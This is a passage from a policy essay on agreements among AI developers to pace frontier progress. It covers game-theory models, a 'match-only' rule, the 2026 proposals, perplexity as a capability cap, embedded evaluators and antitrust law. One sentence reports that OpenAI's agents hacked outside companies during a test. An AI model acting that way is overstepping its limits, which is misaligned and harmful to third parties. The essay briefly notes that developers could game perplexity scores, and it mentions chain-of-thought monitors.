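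In a sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume by choosing any speed from zero to a maximum and changing it at will. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only when the frontier is ahead of it. Under the paper's "pacing strategy", a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides when to pause and wait. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance together at the speed of that research. This is close to a match-only rule, except that level firms may move together as safety improves.

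In this model, racing can last forever when the danger is low but not when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms could end up in either. In one such case, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 by pacing and about 0.34 by racing, measured relative to their initial profits. A firm slightly ahead would get 0.3396 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the firm's best reply to a rival that always races.

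Firms in the sequel can also enforce restraint with the harsher threat of racing forever after any departure from the agreed pace. Under the paper's conditions, this threat sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing and can see each other's progress. Hidden capabilities weaken the threat, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. A developer that follows the match-only rule threatens only to catch up and then stop, so a rival has less to fear from breaking a freeze.

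## What an agreement would have to add to the rule

Developers who wanted a lasting freeze could write harsher penalties into an agreement than the match-only rule contains. The rule would still be a good starting text. It fits into one sentence, and every signatory accepts the same restriction, so no company has to admit to being more dangerous than its rivals. If every developer able to raise the frontier signs, the agreement caps it at its present level, which negotiators may accept even if they disagree about whether danger begins at 120 points or 160.

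Signing is also less risky than accepting a fixed cap, because if an outsider passes the frontier, the signatories may follow at once without renegotiating or breaking the agreement.

But the leader sacrifices more than the others even when the rule is worded the same for everyone. With A at 100 points, B at 95 and C at 80, A gives up its lead while B and C gain time to catch up. A loses less when the companies are close together, as they seem to be now. Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

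However, the rule is badly incomplete as an agreement. It has no way to raise the cap or to decide who goes first when the cap rises. It also lacks a shared measure of capability, a means of verification and a list of developers who must join, and it can't give competitors legal permission to agree. Proposals from the second half of 2026 would supply some of these elements.

### The proposals of 2026

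In July, AI company employees signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signatures from employees at every US frontier AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, but an employee petition doesn't commit any company to slow down.

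Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out a three-step plan. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

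On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and block models that reached certain capability thresholds without better safeguards. It would also impose a waiting period before a new frontier model could help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

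OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It wants evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had suggested this eight days earlier.

| Proposal | Raising the cap | Shared measure | Verification | Who must join | Legal permission |
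|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | not covered | asks for tools | asks for tools | an international effort, with no named members | asks for government help |
| Amodei, September | limits on pace, without figures | not covered | embedded evaluators | companies in democracies, then other countries | asks for government support |
| Amodei, November | after a wait, and with better safeguards at thresholds | thresholds, with no chosen metric | embedded evaluators and mandatory testing | developers under US law | a law would replace the agreement |
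| OpenAI, November | once a developer shows sufficient safeguards | perplexity and other tests | not covered | every frontier lab, with none named | not covered |

None of these proposals is a match-only rule, and Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". But they are still evidence of what companies think they would need before they could restrain themselves together.

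### Raising the cap

A match-only agreement freezes the frontier until the signatories amend it. If they expect safeguards to improve, they will want a way to advance again, but the rule provides no way to decide who may do so because it forbids everyone from going first.

Developers could agree to take turns leading. Suppose developers A to E start at 100 points, and each in turn may go 10 points past the frontier while the others wait and then catch up. A reaches 110 after eight months. B, still at 100, then has to gain 20 points, 10 to catch up and 10 to lead, which takes about 17 months at 14 points a year. With everyone needing to gain 20 points like this, the frontier rises by about 5.6 points a year on average, which is slower than E, the slowest of the five, would go alone. The frontier reaches 160 after about nine and a half years, compared with four years if nobody adopted any rule.

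If developers took turns leading, they would share the commercial rewards, which might help persuade companies to sign. But the developer with the worst safeguards would get a turn too, and if a developer ran out of money during its turn, all the others would have to wait. The agreement would therefore need a way to skip a developer.

An agreed schedule avoids these problems by raising the cap for everyone at once, for example by 7 points a year. Nobody has to go first, because all five developers may build up to the new cap, and the frontier reaches 160 after about eight and a half years. However, the cap rises whether or not anyone is ready. If safeguards improve by only 5 points a year, they are 10 points behind the cap after five years.

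Amodei's waiting period works somewhat like a schedule. Suppose that developers can't begin a new generation of models until the previous one is allowed to help. This assumption exaggerates the effect, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Under it, the number of generations per year would be as follows.

| Wait | Each generation takes six months of work | Each generation takes one month of work | Highest number possible |
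|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 | no limit |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4 |

Anthropic's 14 days would barely slow a company that needs six months for each generation. The longer waits would matter most if AI did so much of the research that a generation took only weeks. But they limit only the number of generations, and a single generation could still be a very large advance.

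According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's own wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A model that only matched the frontier would presumably be exempt. The wait therefore puts a developer at a small disadvantage for leading, whereas the match-only rule forbids leading.

OpenAI's method lets developers advance once they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. If each developer needs its own permission, the one with the best safeguards goes first, and companies have a reason to compete on safety. Individual permission also fixes a flaw in the match-only rule, because B can no longer go to 110 just because A did. If all developers must instead qualify before any may advance, nobody gains from going first, but one careless developer can hold up everyone else.

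I expect careful signatories would prefer separate permissions, perhaps with a minimum wait as well. These would work only if somebody can judge whether safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI says people must still be able to monitor what models do. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Neither he nor OpenAI has defined when such a tool would be good enough.

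### Perplexity as a shared measure

A cap also needs a scale that all the signatories accept. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

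and perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a cap on capability would be a *floor* on perplexity.

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed collection of company code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 in log-perplexity and GPT-4 about 0.91, which is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.5, assuming the usual natural logarithm. At about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, a model began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects new capabilities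 between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

The score is available during pretraining, so a capped developer could stop training as the score approached the limit. This would help prevent the random overshoots that otherwise push the frontier up.

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces:

- Developers use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
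- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, smaller improvements would mean larger gains in intelligence.

Part of the comparison problem is arithmetic. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one model's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200 longer ones, their log-perplexities (average loss per token) are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

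Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this correction when he published a score for his company's MAI-2 Base model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the figure as 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its evaluation set and cuts text into tokens the same way, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable. Suleyman called this a special case. Other developers would need a different evaluation set, and keeping it secret would be important, because a company that trained on the test data could lower its score without building a generally better model. (A company that wanted to hide an advance would have the opposite incentive, to report a worse score than its model deserved.)

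The perplexity score does not capture the later stages of training, which is a more serious problem for a cap. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years separate them. A cap set at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of the progress between those two models. A cap adopted today would give developers a strong incentive to move their effort into reasoning and other later training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

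A cap would therefore have to use both perplexity and tests of the finished model, as OpenAI proposes. Anthropic prefers capability tests, but Mowshowitz criticises it for not naming a specific alternative metric. Anthropic also hasn't published its own perplexity scores. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

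### Verification from inside the companies

Someone needs access to unreleased models to verify a rule that covers them. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

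Anthropic has begun to do this. In October it agreed to independent assessment by METR, whose researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is good evidence that outsiders can learn something important about a company's pace. But Anthropic redacted much of the data from the public report, so rivals would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of its evidence. Critics complained that the redactions made the result hard to assess, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity.

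The match-only rule makes this harder than a fixed cap would. If the best existing model is an unreleased one at A, B can't know its own limit without learning how capable that model is, and A would be reluctant to share that. With a fixed cap, evaluators at each company would only have to report whether any model had passed it. Once the frontier has stopped moving, evaluators could record the highest level and announce it once, and a match-only agreement could then work the same way.

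Anthropic's delay shows why outside checks are needed. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The 14-day wait is also hard to check because it exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. These criticisms seem right about what the public can check, although embedded evaluators might see much more. Tech Trenches also concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So there probably was a delay, but its length and cost are much harder to know.

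OpenAI's proposal has a larger gap because it doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Firms may keep racing if they would be slow to learn that a rival had stopped, so an agreement without monitoring could fail even if every company wanted it to work.

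### Who has to join, and when the pledge binds

Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer froze and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, a Chinese developer would set the frontier within six to 12 months. An agreement meant to last for years has to include Chinese developers or limit their progress in some other way. Amodei's September plan doesn't address them until its third step, and his proposed law wouldn't bind them.

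A 60 to 90 day wait would reduce the lead by less. Even if it delayed each generation of American models by the full wait, a lead of that size would take two to six generations to disappear. But the generations may come quickly, and the lead may already be smaller than Amodei thinks.

Once the negotiators know who has to join, they can decide when the pledge takes effect. An open-ended match-only pledge binds a developer from the day it signs, whether or not others have signed. This is simple, and a company can do it alone. But the pledge might achieve nothing as long as a faster developer hasn't joined.

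The alternative is a pledge that binds nobody until every company on a named list has signed. Suppose the list is companies A to E. A can sign and continue at full speed, because its signature commits it to stop only once the other four have signed too. The pledge binds all five on the day the last one signs. This avoids the trap where each company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, because each is waiting for the others to sign, not to slow down.

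Such a pledge also changes the choice each developer faces. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B would earn 12 by advancing alone, 10 if both developers held back and 8.8 if both advanced. When A has signed a pledge that requires both signatures, B can't get 12 by refusing to sign, because A would then advance as well. B's choice is between 8.8 and 10, so it should sign. (It could still sign and then cheat for the 12, which is why verification and penalties matter.)

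Any developer on the list can block the pledge by refusing to sign. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still hasn't taken effect because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first, and some haven't. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all five would sign would be only 33%. Requiring any four signatures would raise the pledge's chance of taking effect to 74%, but the frontier would then advance at the pace of whoever stayed out. It would be better to name the fastest developers and leave out those too far behind to catch up soon, provided that the pledge expires or adds developers as they near the frontier.

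Anthropic's June statement about slowing down if others verifiably did so is an early version of a conditional pledge, but it is vague because it doesn't name the other developers or define slowing. Scientific American reported that Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements as a loose model. It also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought the statement wasn't a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. Naming the developers and setting a starting date would answer part of that criticism, since everyone could see which company was refusing.

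The match-only rule could still serve as a fallback in such a pledge. If an outsider passed the cap, signatories could match it, but only up to the level their own safeguards could handle.

### Whether competitors may agree

The Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that pacing agreements raise significant problems under the act because people could characterise them as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The firm adds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

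A match-only agreement looks especially exposed to legal challenge, since it consists entirely of a promise by competitors not to build a better product than the best one available. A pledge that took effect once rivals had signed would solve the coordination problem, but it would also increase the legal risk by making it even easier to show that an agreement existed.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase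 output and favour competition. If Bergmayer is right, an agreement to advance only with adequate safeguards would be easier to defend than an agreement never to lead, even if both slowed frontier development equally.

Safeguard agreements can break the law too. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would have to treat any shared safety standard as a minimum that each could exceed.

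Four consumers have already sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Although these are only allegations, the case shows that a developer could be sued for announcing its own restraint and publicly encouraging rivals to copy it.

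Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation even if the fear is unfounded. US agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they had not replaced by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

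Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks his company, Anthropic and Google don't need a waiver to work together on safety (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

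Both could be right, but that wouldn't help a match-only agreement much. Felstead's list of possible collaborations runs from joint testing and sharing incident reports to an agreed pause, which is much closer to restricting output than the other two are. Lawfare argues that a pause raises the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form".

A law like the one Amodei proposes would be a cleaner solution. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait, the companies would obey the same rule without having to agree with one another. The law could also solve the problem of the last signatory, at least among American companies.

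### What rivals did during Anthropic's delay

Rivals kept releasing models. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently on 18 November, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's proposal and a weaker source than a major news organisation.

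These releases don't show that rivals took advantage of the delay, because the companies must have trained the models before most of the delay had happened. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, although it has since paused general releases of new frontier models. A better test is whether OpenAI and Google changed their training schedules in response, but neither has published enough for outsiders to know. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2, so OpenAI has continued to advance.

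The delay was also small. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress comes to about 1.6 points, less than the 2 points by which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1. Amodei called the delay "substantial", which is fair given how close the companies are. But OpenAI could reasonably say the same about its own pause in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". The companies slowed down at different times and for their own reasons, and neither pause required the other company to do anything.

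### Objections from both sides

Opponents of any slowdown worry about who would control it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expects companies with many lawyers to end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, described the antitrust request as a pretext for a cartel.

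This worry has some basis. The match-only rule lets newcomers catch up but prevents them from winning customers with a better model, which is usually how a newcomer displaces an established company. If the cap stayed in place for years, the companies at the frontier might face little pressure except on price. An agreement that let any developer advance once it had shown adequate safeguards would be fairer, if smaller companies could afford the tests.

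Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That is probably true of harms customers notice. The incentive is much weaker for incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies during a test, because the victims weren't buying the model and it wasn't yet for sale.

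*Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, raises a narrower objection. It supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but warns that policies may treat the ordinary use of AI in AI research as a disease, which would harm economic growth and medicine. This seems a good reason to prefer a waiting period for new models over a ban on using any AI in research.

Supporters of a ban think the 2026 proposals are far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that nothing in Amodei's November essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, as Common Dreams reports. The waiting-period arithmetic above partly supports him, because a 60-day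 wait would still permit up to six generations a year, three times as many as a company can produce if it now needs six months for each.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of the sensible things in the essay. As Bullock suggests, an easy test would be to write a strong bill and see whether Anthropic backs it.

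Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models case by case could lend legitimacy to dangerous development. If they are right, permission based on safeguards is the worst way to raise the cap, because nobody can tell when a developer qualifies. People who hold this view would see it as an advantage that the match-only rule has no way to raise the cap, but they would still need the other four elements to maintain the freeze.
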